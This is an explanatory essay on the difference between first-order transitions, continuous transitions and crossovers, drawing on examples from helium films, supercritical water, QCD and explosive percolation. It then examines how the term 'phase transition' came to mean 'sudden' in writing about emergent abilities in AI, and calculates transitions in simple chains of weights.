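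Let K be the stiffness divided by the temperature, in suitable units, and let R be the width of the film divided by the width of a vortex core. A single vortex has an energy, divided by the temperature, of πK ln R. It can sit in about R² places, which gives it an entropy of 2 ln R. Its free energy, divided by the temperature, is therefore

(πK − 2) ln R.

If K is above 2/π, or about 0.64, the free energy needed to add a single vortex grows without limit as the film gets larger, so single vortices don't appear. If K is below 2/π, vortices lower the free energy, so they multiply and reduce the stiffness to zero. A large film therefore cannot have a K between 0 and 2/π. As the film warms, K falls gradually to 2/π and then jumps to zero.

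This argument treats one vortex at a time, but fuller theories, which include the interactions between vortices, give the same figure. Jakubczyk, Dupuis and Delamotte (2014), in *Reexamination of the nonperturbative renormalization-group approach to the Kosterlitz-Thouless transition*, cite 2/π as the exact result and obtain 0.64 from an independent approximation. In simulations, which are always of finite films, the drop looks smooth. *Direct Evidence of the Discontinuous Character of the Kosterlitz-Thouless Jump* gets around this by considering the free energy of a film under a small twist Δ:

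F = K Δ²/2 + K₄ Δ⁴/24.

The untwisted state has the lowest free energy, so K₄ could not be negative at the transition if K were zero there. In simulations, K₄ appears to approach a negative value, so K cannot go continuously to zero.

The specific heat behaves quite differently. The latent heat of a first-order transition would produce an infinitely narrow spike in it, but Nelson reports only a rounded maximum, at a temperature somewhat above the transition. At the transition itself, the theory predicts a term that behaves like e^(−1/√x), where x is the distance from the critical temperature. This is about 0.00005 at x = 0.01 and about 10⁻⁴³ at x = 0.0001. The term and all its derivatives shrink to zero at x = 0, so every term of its power series there is zero, although the function is not zero for x > 0. The free energy is therefore non-analytic, as a phase transition requires, but none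 of its derivatives jumps. Physicists call this an infinite-order transition, and Nelson calls the non-analytic part of the specific heat unobservable.

If the stiffness counted as the order parameter, the definition in the first section would make this transition first-order, because the stiffness jumps from zero in one phase to a positive value in the other. Physicists do not classify it that way, because there is no latent heat and no derivative of the free energy jumps. The order parameter of bulk helium, which corresponds to the average direction of the needles, cannot be used to classify the transition either. In a large enough film it is zero in both phases, because small twists add up over long distances.

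The same transition can therefore have a jump in one quantity but not in another. In Landau's fourth-power model, the specific heat jumps but the order parameter does not. In the helium film, an oscillating surface would show a jump at the critical temperature, while a calorimeter would show nothing there.

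## Crossovers, and how a jump is told from a steep rise

The specific heat of a helium film peaks at a temperature where no transition takes place. A whole substance can also change character without a transition. This is called a crossover, and it has no non-analytic point between the two regimes. Water normally turns into vapour by boiling, but it can also do so by a crossover.

### From water to steam without boiling

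Water's critical point lies at about 374 °C and 22 megapascals, roughly 220 times atmospheric pressure. As *Microscale physics and macroscale convective heat transfer in supercritical fluids* (2024) explains, the latent heat of boiling gradually decreases to zero at the critical point. In standard steam tables it is 2,257 kilojoules per kilogram at 100 °C, about 1,400 at 300 °C and about 440 at 370 °C. Above the critical pressure, water does not boil at any temperature.

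An experimenter can therefore turn water into steam by going around the critical point. The table gives one such route, with approximate densities.

| Step | Temperature | Pressure (megapascals) | Density (kilograms per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with cold water | 20 °C | 0.1 | 998 |
| Compress it | 20 °C | 25 | 1,009 |
| Heat it | 375 °C | 25 | 505 |
| Heat it further | 400 °C | 25 | 167 |
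| Release the pressure | 400 °C | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Let it cool | 150 °C | 0.1 | 0.52 |

The result is ordinary steam. Heating the cold water to 150 °C at 0.1 megapascals produces the same steam, but the density jumps from 958 to 0.6 instead of passing through every value in between, as it does on the detour. We therefore can't tell whether a system jumped just from knowing that it started in one state and ended in a very different one.

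The detour also has a steep stretch. According to *Supercritical Fluid*, a page on nuclear reactor engineering, the properties of water at 25 megapascals change most between 372 °C and 392 °C. The change gets steeper without limit as the pressure gets closer to the critical pressure, but at any fixed pressure above it, the curve is smooth and its slope is finite.

Crossovers also lack a definite location. *Thermodynamic Crossovers in Supercritical Matter* (2026) notes that a true transition happens at the same point whatever path one takes to it. Researchers have proposed several lines to separate liquid-like from gas-like water above the critical point, each based on a different property. *Physical Signatures of Supercritical Fluid Boundaries* (2025) describes a common picture with one dividing line and more recent work with two. It is still an open question whether the two lines separate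 three distinct states or are just different signs of one continuous crossover.

### Quarks and hadrons in the early universe

For the first few microseconds after the Big Bang, the universe was too hot for protons and neutrons to exist. It was filled with a plasma of quarks, which make up protons and neutrons, and gluons, which hold quarks together. Once it had cooled to roughly two trillion degrees, the quarks combined into protons, neutrons and other particles, known collectively as hadrons.

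For a long time, physicists did not know whether this change was first-order, continuous or a crossover. If it had been strongly first-order, the plasma would have supercooled, and bubbles of hadrons would have formed, grown and collided. The collisions could have produced gravitational waves, and the uneven matter left behind would have affected how the first atomic nuclei formed.

Aoki, Endrődi and colleagues (2006), in *The order of the quantum chromodynamics transition predicted by the standard model*, found that it was a crossover. They simulated quarks and gluons on a lattice, a grid that replaces continuous space and time, and calculated a susceptibility at each temperature. Here the mass of the lightest quarks plays the part of the outside field on a magnet. (Heating a magnet in a steady field also gives a crossover.)

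The susceptibility peaks near the temperature of the change whether or not there is a transition, so the peak alone does not distinguish a transition from a crossover. The two differ in how the peak changes as the simulated volume V increases.

| Type of change | Height of the peak | Width of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| First-order transition | grows in proportion to V | shrinks in proportion to 1/V |
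| Continuous transition | usually grows as a smaller power of V | shrinks as a power of V |
| Crossover | levels off | levels off |

Aoki and colleagues' largest volume was eight times their smallest, so a first-order transition would have made the peak eight times higher, but they saw no growth.

The grid could have caused this result. In a related theory with three equally heavy quarks, one way of setting up the grid had given a first-order transition and another a crossover. So the team repeated the calculation with four grid spacings, at three fixed volumes, and extrapolated to a spacing of zero. The peak still did not grow as the volume increased about fivefold. For a true transition, the reciprocal of the peak's height should approach zero as the volume goes to infinity. In their units, it approached 22, with an uncertainty of 2. They describe the change as "rapid", "as opposed to a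 jump".

The same test does detect a jump when there is one. *Recent Result in QCD Thermodynamics from the Lattice* (2007) and *Lattice QCD* (2014) both report that the peak grows in proportion to the volume in a simplified theory with gluons but no quarks.

### Why every finite system is a crossover

A simulation has a finite volume, and so does a glass of water, so strictly speaking all their curves are smooth. A very simple magnet shows how a jump can nevertheless develop. Suppose N spins are locked together, so that they all point up or all point down. An outside field h, measured in units that take account of the temperature, gives the block an energy of −Nh when it points up and +Nh when it points down. The two states then have probabilities in the ratio e^(Nh) to e^(−Nh), and the average magnetisation per spin is

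m = (e^(Nh) − e^(−Nh)) / (e^(Nh) + e^(−Nh)) = tanh(Nh).

| N | m at h = 0.001 | Range of h in which m goes from −0.9 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.0029 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.000029 |

The function tanh(Nh) is analytic at h = 0 for every finite N. It becomes discontinuous there only in the limit of infinite N, where m equals −1 for all negative h and +1 for all positive h.

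The slope of this curve, the susceptibility, peaks at h = 0. The peak has height N and a width proportional to 1/N, which is the first-order pattern in the lattice test. The area under the peak is always 2, the size of the jump.

Suppose a measured curve follows tanh(1000h). It may come from a block of 1,000 locked spins, in which case a larger block would have a steeper curve and the limit would be a jump. Or it may come from a large magnet whose spins are locked in separate groups of 1,000 that don't interact. Adding more groups wouldn't alter the curve, so the rise would be a crossover at any size. Because both systems produce the same curve, only measurements at other sizes can tell them apart.

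Freezing and boiling in a kettle both count as transitions because they involve so many molecules that nobody could tell the curve from a true jump. Calculations are also easier in the limit of infinite size, and that limit separates changes that keep getting sharper as the system grows from those that don't.

Philosophers disagree about this idealisation. Craig Callender argued in 2001 that phase transitions should not be identified with mathematical singularities, since real water is finite and still freezes. Robert Batterman holds that the singularities are indispensable, because physicists need the infinite limit to explain why very different substances behave alike near their transitions. Jeremy Butterfield holds that large finite systems already show approximately the behaviour that the limit gives exactly, so nothing infinite has to be real. None of them disputes that the curve for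 a finite sample is smooth.

### Tests for a true jump

Physicists use four main tests to decide whether a change has a jump.

| Test | What it detects | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated measurements at the transition fall into two groups | Two competing states, with little in between | Separate runs may reach the transition at slightly different points |
| Hysteresis | Metastable states | A slow system can show hysteresis without a jump |
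| Latent heat | A gap in the entropy | The amount may be too small to measure, and some systems have no heat to measure |
| The gap stays open as the system grows | The jump itself | The gap may close too slowly for anyone to notice |

The two-peaked test depends on how the peaks change as the system grows. Grassberger, Christensen and colleagues (2011) explain in *Explosive Percolation is Continuous, but with Unusual Finite Size Behavior* that at a typical first-order transition, the valley between the peaks deepens and the distance between them settles at the size of the jump. The valley deepens because a sample between the peaks contains both phases, and the boundary between the phases takes energy to form. A continuous transition can also have two peaks, as in the Ising magnet, but they move closer together as the system grows.

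Two of the tests could not be used on explosive percolation, a process that repeatedly picks two possible links at random and adds the one that joins clusters with the smaller product of sizes. The network has no latent heat. It also has no hysteresis loop, because the process runs only one way; da Costa and colleagues point out that only adding links makes sense. Researchers therefore had to rely on the two-peaked test and the size of the gap, and both seemed at first to show a jump.

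### How specialists misjudged explosive percolation

At a workshop in 2000, Dimitris Achlioptas asked whether choosing between two links at each step could shift the point at which a giant cluster appears. According to Riordan and Warnke, Béla Bollobás suggested the product rule as the one most likely to delay it. By 2004, simulations by Raissa D'Souza and others strongly suggested that the rule did more than delay the cluster. Achlioptas, D'Souza and Joel Spencer reported the jump in *Explosive percolation in random networks* (2009).

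Their simulations went up to about 60 million nodes, according to D'Souza's later review with Jan Nagler, *Explosive Percolation* (2015). In an ordinary random network of n nodes, the largest cluster needs about n/5 links to grow from √n nodes to n/2, whatever the size of n. Under the product rule, it needed at most 2n^(2/3) links. For 60 million nodes, that is about 300,000 links, or half a percent of n, and the percentage kept falling as the network grew. If it fell to zero, the largest cluster would jump.

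D'Souza's slides, *Explosive percolation in random graphs*, provide a second piece of evidence by giving the share of nodes in the largest cluster after the process has added 0.0005 links per node beyond the threshold. In an ordinary random network, this share shrinks as the network grows, but under the product rule it increased roughly as 0.001 n^(1/3) for n nodes, from about 0.17 with 5 million nodes to about 0.37 with 50 million.

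Neither trend could continue indefinitely. The second would put the whole network in one cluster at a billion nodes, so it had to flatten out before then. The first also levels off, but at a very low value. Grassberger and colleagues later measured the exponent β for the product rule as 0.086. If the largest cluster's share were exactly x^0.086, where x is the number of links per node added since the threshold, it would reach one half at x = 0.0003. In an infinite network, that growth would take 0.03 percent of n links, which is a narrow window but not a jump. The simulations had not reached windows that narrow, so a trend towards 0.03 percent looked like a trend towards zero.

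Other groups soon found the same apparent jump on lattices and on scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have very many links. Radicchi and Fortunato (2010), in *Explosive percolation*, confirmed it in every system they tried, but also found that cluster sizes followed power laws, which are typical of continuous transitions. They called the transition "kind of hybrid". D'Souza also calls it hybrid in her slides, because the average cluster size diverged at the threshold. In hindsight, the power laws were a strong hint that the transition was not really discontinuous. But by Grassberger and colleagues' count, all but one of the papers that followed the 2009 report agreed that it was.

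The paper by da Costa and colleagues was the exception. Their simulation was over 30 times larger than those of 2009 but still could not rule out a gap of up to 0.05. Their equations for the infinite network lowered that limit to 0.005, and their analytical argument for continuity started from the power laws in the cluster sizes.

Opinion shifted quickly after that. In *Continuity of the Explosive Percolation Transition*, Lee, Kim and Park (2011) simulated networks of up to 2³⁷ (about 137 billion) nodes and concluded from how their results changed with network size that the transition was continuous. In *Explosive percolation in graphs*, Fortunato and Radicchi (2011) surveyed the numerical evidence again and now found it consistent with a continuous transition. Riordan and Warnke proved that the transition is continuous the same year.

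### Two peaks without a jump

The two-peaked test was misleading for longer. At the threshold, most simulated networks had either no large cluster or a fully grown one. The valley between these two peaks was deeper in larger networks, as it is at a first-order transition, and at least one group took this as clear evidence of one.

Grassberger and colleagues checked whether the peaks stayed apart as the network grew. They simulated four versions of explosive percolation with up to 67 million nodes, running each more than 10,000 times even at the largest size. In all four, both peaks moved towards zero. Under the product rule, the position of the upper peak shrank as n^(−0.04) and that of the lower peak as n^(−0.27).

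At that rate, doubling the network lowers the upper peak by less than 3 percent, and halving the peak takes about 30 million times as many nodes. The lower peak falls faster, so the gap between them widens at first and shrinks only in larger networks. Tests on small networks alone would show only the widening. Tian and Shi (2010), in *The Nature of Explosive Percolation Phase Transition*, describe the result as a continuous transition "with first-order-like finite-size effect".

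The peaks arise because each simulated network reaches its threshold at a slightly different point. Li, Wang and Deng (2024) measured this scatter in *Explosive percolation in finite dimensions*. As a share of the network's size, the scatter shrinks as n^(−1/2), while the width of the transition within a single run shrinks faster, as about n^(−0.74) under the product rule. If both constants of proportionality are 1, the scatter in a network of 100 million nodes is about 80 times the width. At any number of links, almost every run is therefore clearly before or clearly after its own transition, so pooling the runs gives two peaks.

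Li and colleagues removed the effect by measuring each run relative to the moment its largest cluster made its biggest single gain. The data then followed the usual rules for continuous transitions, including on lattices of two to six dimensions. Pooling other kinds of repeated runs can cause the same problem, for example neural network training runs that start from different random seeds.

### How small a change in the rule brings the jump back

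Neither a steep curve at one size nor the trend over the sizes available in 2009 could show whether this transition was a jump or continuous. A proof about the rule settled that it was continuous, though slightly different rules do produce jumps.

Riordan and Warnke's theorem requires the number of nodes drawn at random at each step to stay fixed. D'Souza and Nagler note that a jump becomes possible if this number grows with the size of the network, however slowly, for example as log log n. Rounded up, log log n is 3 for a million nodes and only 4 for 10¹⁸, so a rule that allows a jump in the limit might be nearly indistinguishable in practice from one that does not.

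Rewiring can also produce a jump. In the model from *Discontinuous transition in explosive percolation via local suppression* (Cho, 2025), each step adds a random link, and nearby nodes then move their existing links to the smallest clusters within reach. When the underlying network is a tree, the order parameter has a true jump, although on average only about three nodes have to rewire after each new link, even at the threshold.

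In a real network, a continuous transition may look like a jump. D'Souza and Nagler describe how much the largest cluster can gain from a single link. Under some rules, the biggest gain is the same share of the network at every size, and the transition has a jump. Under the product rule, that share shrinks as n^(−0.065), where n is the number of nodes, so it is still about 40 percent as large in a network with a million times as many nodes. The transition is continuous because the share goes to zero as n goes to infinity. But even in networks far larger than any that exist, one added link can suddenly connect a large part of the whole.

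## How "phase transition" came to mean "sudden" in writing about AI

In 1987 Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg predicted that large AI systems would undergo "sudden phase transitions" once the connectivity of their parts passed a critical value. Writers on language models have since cited their paper when defining emergent abilities. But the transition Huberman and Hogg calculated is continuous, and the amount of work a program does diverges there, not its capability.

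### Search trees and spreading activity

Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, works through their model. One computing process starts z others on average, each of those starts z more, and so on. When z is less than 1, the average total is

1 + z + z² + … = 1/(1 − z).

This is the formula for the average cluster size in a random network, with z in place of c, so the average size becomes infinite at z = 1.

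The model applies to a program that looks for one item in a branching tree of choices. Each choice has b options, only one of them right. A rule of thumb rejects most of the wrong options but lets each through with probability p. Those it lets through lead into false trails, which branch z = bp times at each step, and on average the program explores half of these trails before it takes the right option. In a very deep tree, it examines

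n = (2 − z − p) / (2(1 − z))

nodes for each level it descends. The table gives some values for b = 10, with the corresponding figures for a tree of only 100 levels.

| z | p | Nodes per level, infinitely deep tree | Nodes per level, 100 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 5.05 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.099 | 45.6 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.1 | infinite | 23 |
| 1.01 | 0.101 | infinite | 33 |
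| 1.1 | 0.11 | infinite | 6,800 |

The total work grows in proportion to the depth of the tree when z is below 1, and exponentially with depth when z is above 1. In the 100-level tree, improving the rule of thumb from p = 0.11 to p = 0.09 cuts the search from about 680,000 nodes to 465. That could easily look like a leap in ability, but the work falls continuously as p decreases.

The natural order parameter here is the probability that a false trail never ends. It is zero up to z = 1, about 0.02 at z = 1.01 and about 0.19 at z = 1.1. It therefore rises continuously from zero, but its slope changes abruptly at z = 1, much as the size of the largest cluster does in a random network. Huberman and Hogg stated their control parameter and derived the threshold, and "sudden" in their paper can only refer to a steep change near that threshold.

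Jeff Shrager, Hogg and Huberman also simulated networks of 100 nodes in which active nodes pass some of their activity to their neighbours. As they raised the number of links from 20 to 100, the share of active nodes increased, and it fluctuated most near the predicted threshold. Luu notes that the change was less sharp because the networks were small.

### Chover's row of cells

In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, Chover (1988) was more careful about the size of the system. His simplest model is an infinite row of nerve cells. A cell that has just fired must rest for one step. A resting cell fires on the next step if both its neighbours have just fired, and with probability p if only one has. Chover asks whether activity that starts in one cell dies out.

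The active cells always form an alternating stretch of firing and silent ones. At each step, the stretch gets longer by two cells with probability p² and shorter by two with probability (1 − p)², and otherwise it keeps its length. Below p = 1/2 it shrinks on average and must eventually vanish. Above p = 1/2, the chance that it survives forever is

1 − ((1 − p)/p)².

This is 0.08 at p = 0.51 and 0.56 at p = 0.6, so the transition is again continuous. But the average time until the activity dies out does diverge, rising from 5 steps at p = 0.4 to 50 at p = 0.49.

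In a finite row, the transition disappears. If the number of cells is odd, the activity eventually dies out at every p below 1, so the long-run outcome is the same on both sides of 1/2. How long the activity lasts still changes greatly. Chover simulated a more complicated version with 200 cells. At p = 0.10 the firing stopped after 115 steps, and at p = 0.20 it was still going when he ended the run at step 525. He called such long-lived activity "metastable" and wrote that finite networks may have no phase transition in the classical sense, only a marked change in temporary behaviour.

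Computer scientists and physicists kept this more exact usage in the 1990s. Selman (1995), in *Stochastic Search and Phase Transitions*, applied the term to puzzles with many constraints, which are hardest at a critical ratio of constraints to variables. In very large random puzzles, the share that can be solved falls from nearly all to nearly none at that ratio. A probability can jump like this even when the underlying transition is continuous. For example, the chance that a random network contains a giant cluster goes from 0 to 1 at c = 1, although the cluster's size grows continuously from zero. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, reviewed models from statistical physics in which the competition between training error and entropy may lead to discontinuities. Researchers in this tradition calculate whether a given model has a jump.

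### What Anderson argued

Many papers on emergent abilities also cite the essay *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972). Philip Anderson, a physicist who studied solids, argued against the view that only particle physicists do fundamental work. He accepted that large collections of particles obey the same basic laws as small ones. But he thought that knowing those laws is not enough to predict how a large collection will behave, so each level of organisation needs its own concepts.

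His main example is broken symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with nitrogen at the tip. The laws of physics don't favour either orientation of the pyramid, and the molecule inverts, switching from one to the other, about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar molecule that is twice as heavy, inverts a tenth as often. Nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, inverting at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never inverts, so chemists can treat its left-handed and right-handed forms as different things. This lasting handedness is a new property, but it doesn't appear at any particular size, so the change is a crossover if the number of atoms is the control parameter.

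Later in the essay, Anderson writes that in the limit of infinitely many particles, matter undergoes "mathematically sharp, singular" phase transitions to states with less symmetry. "Singular" means non-analytic, which covers continuous transitions as well as first-order ones. The transition to superconductivity, which he calls the most spectacular example, is continuous when there is no magnetic field. He also writes that a crystal displays its symmetry "suddenly and unpredictably", and crystals do form in a first-order transition, but his argument does not depend on the change being sudden.

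He also doesn't use "unpredictable" the way AI researchers usually do. He points out that physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before they managed to explain it. They had failed to derive a phenomenon from known laws, which is different from failing to foresee a sharp rise in a curve. He also warns that complexity in biology and culture may have no useful parallel with complexity in simple matter.

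### How the definition loosened

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, combined these ideas in a 2021 commentary, *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*. He uses "emergence" to mean a qualitative change that results from varying a quantity, and credits the idea to "More Is Different". He calls phase transitions a "companion" to emergence, with melting ice as the example, because emergent behaviour often, but not always, appears quickly at a threshold.

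Ice melts at a single temperature, whereas in Steinhardt's AI example, the language model GPT-3 gained the ability to do arithmetic over a 30-fold increase in model size. He estimates that new capabilities take between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often take years or decades to respond. His practical conclusion rests on this difference in timing, so it would be just as strong if every capability grew smoothly.

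In a blog post the next year, Steinhardt used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, and "phase transition" only for the sharp ones. Later in the post, however, he called all four of his historical examples from AI phase transitions. One was the rise of machine learning as computer storage became cheaper, which he dated to around 1995. By his figures, the price of a gigabyte fell from over $100,000 in 1981 to about $9,000 in 1990, or roughly a quarter each year. Researchers had discussed learning machines since the 1950s, and the approach became dominant during the 1980s and 1990s. The price of storage could serve as a control parameter, but he named no order parameter, and a change that took a decade or more is hard to call sharp.

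The wording that spread furthest comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). They adapt their general definition of emergence from Steinhardt and trace it to Anderson. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, performance stays near chance up to some scale, then rises well above chance. They write that this change is "also known as a *phase transition*", which they define, citing Huberman and Hogg, as a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems.

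The control parameter is the amount of training computation or the number of parameters, and the order parameter is presumably the test score above chance. Wei and colleagues define a phase transition by surprise, and they neither derive a jump nor include one in the definition. All three kinds of change can be surprising. The transition in iron is continuous, but zero magnetisation in hot iron gives no clue to its value below the Curie temperature. The S-curve from the first section is a crossover, yet at x = −0.02 its value is about two billionths, which no test of an AI system could distinguish from zero. Boiling is a jump, but a predictable one, since engineers routinely look up the temperature at which water will boil at a given pressure.

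Huberman and Hogg had a reason to say that small systems mislead. In a tree 10 levels deep, raising z from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the average size of the tree from 6.5 to 16 nodes. In a tree 100 levels deep, the same change increases it from 10 to about 138,000. The threshold is therefore hard to notice in small trees. But Huberman and Hogg calculated where it would lie, so their paper is an odd source for a definition based on unpredictability.

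Their model also separates two quantities that Wei and colleagues combine. The control parameter is z, and the size of the system is the depth of the tree. The change at z = 1 gets sharper as the tree gets deeper. Physicists distinguish a transition from a crossover by checking whether the change sharpens as the system grows. A graph of ability against model size can't be used for this test, because size is itself the control parameter and can't be increased separately. To run the test on language models, researchers would have to measure ability while varying a different control parameter, such as the amount of data per parameter, at several model sizes.

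### The term in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 "phase transition" had become a general word for abruptness. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes it as a broad term for "any abrupt change in a target behavior or metric of interest". On this definition, the second step of the mistaken inference, that phase transitions are jumps, is nearly true. But the first step, that a change in capability is a phase transition, becomes much harder to establish, because one must first show that the change is abrupt. The inference seems to work only if the term has its loose meaning in one step and its technical meaning in the other.

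Writing about AI also applies the term to different pairs of quantities. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), the language of physics "has migrated" to artificial systems, where training time, learning rate or model scale may replace temperature, and accuracy, coherence or statistical dispersion may replace magnetisation. That gives nine possible pairs, and a jump in one is weak evidence of a jump in any of the others.

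Within a few paragraphs, *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) goes from emergent abilities to a "phase change" during a model's training, and concludes that emergent abilities can be understood as phase transitions during training. But Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities by comparing finished models of different sizes. A change partway through one model's training has a different control parameter, and either kind of change could occur without the other.

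Some writers use the term for things other than gains in ability. *Over the Edge of Chaos?* (2024) uses it to suggest that AI progress might reach critical points where performance stalls or declines. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) applies it to jumps in research topics, with calendar time as the control parameter. It also tests an early-warning signal based on publication patterns. The signal flagged 63 percent of the later jumps, but only 27 percent of its alarms were correct, compared with a base rate of 13.5 percent.

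Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues on philosophical grounds that language models have emergent abilities, which he says usually appear suddenly or in leaps. Much of his argument rests on how sensitive neural networks are to small changes. He cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth had as much effect as choosing all the weights afresh. Such sensitivity is a good reason to expect surprises, but it isn't evidence of a jump, because weather is sensitive in the same way and the temperature outside still changes continuously.

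McKenzie (2025), a physicist, makes the strongest claim for the term in *Emergence*, a long survey that runs from physics to sociology. He says that when ChatGPT was released, it was as if the field had undergone a phase transition, and that this is "more than just a physics metaphor" because Wei and colleagues had made it "concrete and rigorous". But the release was sudden in time, since the public saw on one day what researchers had built up over years, whereas Wei and colleagues studied how test scores depend on scale. Their definition includes neither an order parameter nor a limit of infinite size.

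McKenzie is more cautious when he discusses language models a few pages later. He writes that researchers are struggling to agree on measures that show clear discontinuities, and that finding the right order parameter in physics has often taken a brilliant insight. He also distinguishes novelty from discontinuity. Density jumps when a liquid boils, but he sees no qualitative difference between liquid and gas, because one can change smoothly into the other by going around the critical point. Glasses, in contrast, acquire new properties through a smooth crossover.

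*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, is stricter. It holds that anyone who claims emergence must specify a sequence of models and the quantity they are measuring. Without these, one cannot ask whether a sharp transition is real or an artefact of the measurement or of taking a limit.

### Objections from complexity science

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, reject much of the comparison with physics. They doubt that a language model's abilities have distinct phases, partly because some apparent jumps become smooth when scored differently. They also object that temperature is a single number, whereas "scale" refers to a huge body of text, a huge set of changing parameters, or both. Finally, they see little evidence that a jump in a test score reflects a reorganisation inside the network, which outward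 behaviour alone cannot establish.

The objection about scale seems the weakest of these. Temperature also summarises the motion of a huge number of molecules, and physicists often follow one path through several conditions, such as heating water at a fixed pressure. A developer who scales up data and parameters by a fixed recipe follows a path too. The objection does show that the recipe matters. Wei and colleagues note that Chinchilla and Gopher used similar amounts of training computation, though Chinchilla has only a quarter as many parameters. The two models therefore sit at about the same point on a graph of training computation but far apart on a graph of parameters. Water can reach the same final state with or without a jump, depending on the path, so a transition found along one recipe may be absent along another.

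The lack of evidence for internal reorganisation is a more serious problem for anyone who says that a model has entered a new phase. Krakauer and colleagues accept a few candidates for such reorganisation, including an unpublished result on image-recognition networks in which the statistics of the learned weights changed form just as performance began to improve. But a forecast of sudden capability doesn't need this evidence. As they observe, a program that works only when complete will improve discontinuously when someone adds the last piece, and that doesn't make the improvement emergent.

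They also argue that emergence does not require a discontinuity. The essential sign, they say, is a simpler description that still predicts what the system does. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water by its pressure and flow without tracking any molecules. This is close to Anderson's original point. On this view, even conclusive evidence of emergence in a language model would be no reason to expect a jump.

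### The case for the loose usage

The best defence of the loose term is that it warns forecasters about changes they would otherwise miss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, uses "phase transition" for any qualitative shift and explicitly does not assume that the shift is discontinuous. It treats these shifts as important because they make it hard to predict what a model will develop, including whether and when it will acquire a hazardous ability. A forecaster who extrapolates flat test scores from small models to a larger one will be just as wrong whether the true curve has a gap, an infinite slope or a steep but smooth rise.

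This position is reasonable because every real network is finite, so a strict physicist couldn't apply the term to any of them, and people need a name for abilities that trends don't reveal. Steinhardt had a similar purpose when he urged machine-learning researchers not to rely on extrapolation alone. The loose usage is harmless as long as nobody draws conclusions from it that hold only for first-order transitions.

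The difference matters, though, for at least one practical decision. Suppose a developer worries that the next model will have a dangerous ability and considers scaling up in smaller steps. If test scores rise smoothly over a tenfold increase in computation, as in the first section's example, and each new model uses 1.5 times as much computation as the last, five or six models will have intermediate scores, which will give some warning. If the score instead jumps from low to high with no values in between, no model will have an intermediate score, however small the steps.

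## Simple learning models in which the type of transition can be calculated

For a few simple learning systems, theorists can calculate whether performance passes through intermediate levels or skips them. Some of these systems have true jumps, some have continuous transitions, and some have no transition at all. A small change to the setup can turn one type into another.

### A chain of weights

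A neural network computes its output from its input using numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures the network's errors on its training examples. Developers often add a penalty for large weights to the loss to discourage the network from fitting accidental details of the data. The total loss, including this penalty, is analogous to the free energy.

Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, showed that the type of transition depends on the number of layers. A chain of n weights is enough to see why. Each weight multiplies the number it receives and passes the result on. The input is 1, and the correct output is also 1. If every weight equals w, the output is wⁿ and the loss is

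(1 − wⁿ)² + nγw².

The control parameter is γ, the strength of the penalty, and the order parameter is the output. In *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) obtain the same formula as part of the loss of much larger networks. They also show that the penalty evens out the layers' weights during training, which justifies treating the weights in the chain as equal.

With one weight, the loss is lowest at w = 1/(1 + γ). This is a smooth function for all positive γ, so there is no transition.

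With two weights, the slope of the loss is 4w(w² − 1 + γ). If γ is above 1, the slope is zero only at w = 0, and the best network outputs nothing. If γ is below 1, the minimum lies at w² = 1 − γ, so the output grows from zero without a jump as γ falls. The loss expands to 1 − 2(1 − γ)w² + w⁴, which is Landau's formula for a continuous transition.

With three weights, the slope is 6w(γ − w + w⁴), so any minimum other than w = 0 satisfies γ = w − w⁴. The transition lies where this minimum is exactly as low as the one at w = 0, where the loss is 1. Setting (1 − w³)² + 3γw² equal to 1 gives 3γ = 2w − w⁴. Together, the two equations give

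w³ = 1/2 and γ = w/2 ≈ 0.397.

The best output therefore jumps from 0 to 0.5 as γ falls through 0.397.

| γ | Best output, one weight | Best output, two weights | Best output, three weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At γ = 0.1 the three chains perform almost equally well, so we cannot infer from their final performance how they reached it. In longer chains the jump is larger and occurs at a weaker penalty. The same calculation for n weights gives a jump from 0 to (n − 2)/(n − 1), which is 0.67 for four weights and 0.89 for ten.

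At γ = 0.397, the squared error of the three-weight chain falls from 1 to 0.25, but the penalty term rises from 0 to 0.75, so the total loss is 1 on both sides. A graph of the total loss would show a corner rather than a jump. Ziyin and Ueda prove that the lowest achievable loss is a continuous function of γ in every network of finite depth.

### A minimum that training can miss

For small w, the loss of the three-weight chain is close to 1 + 3γw² − 2w³. The squared term outweighs the cubed one when w is small enough, so w = 0 remains a local minimum however weak the penalty is. At γ = 0.1, the barrier between it and the better minimum is at w ≈ 0.1 and is only 0.001 high.

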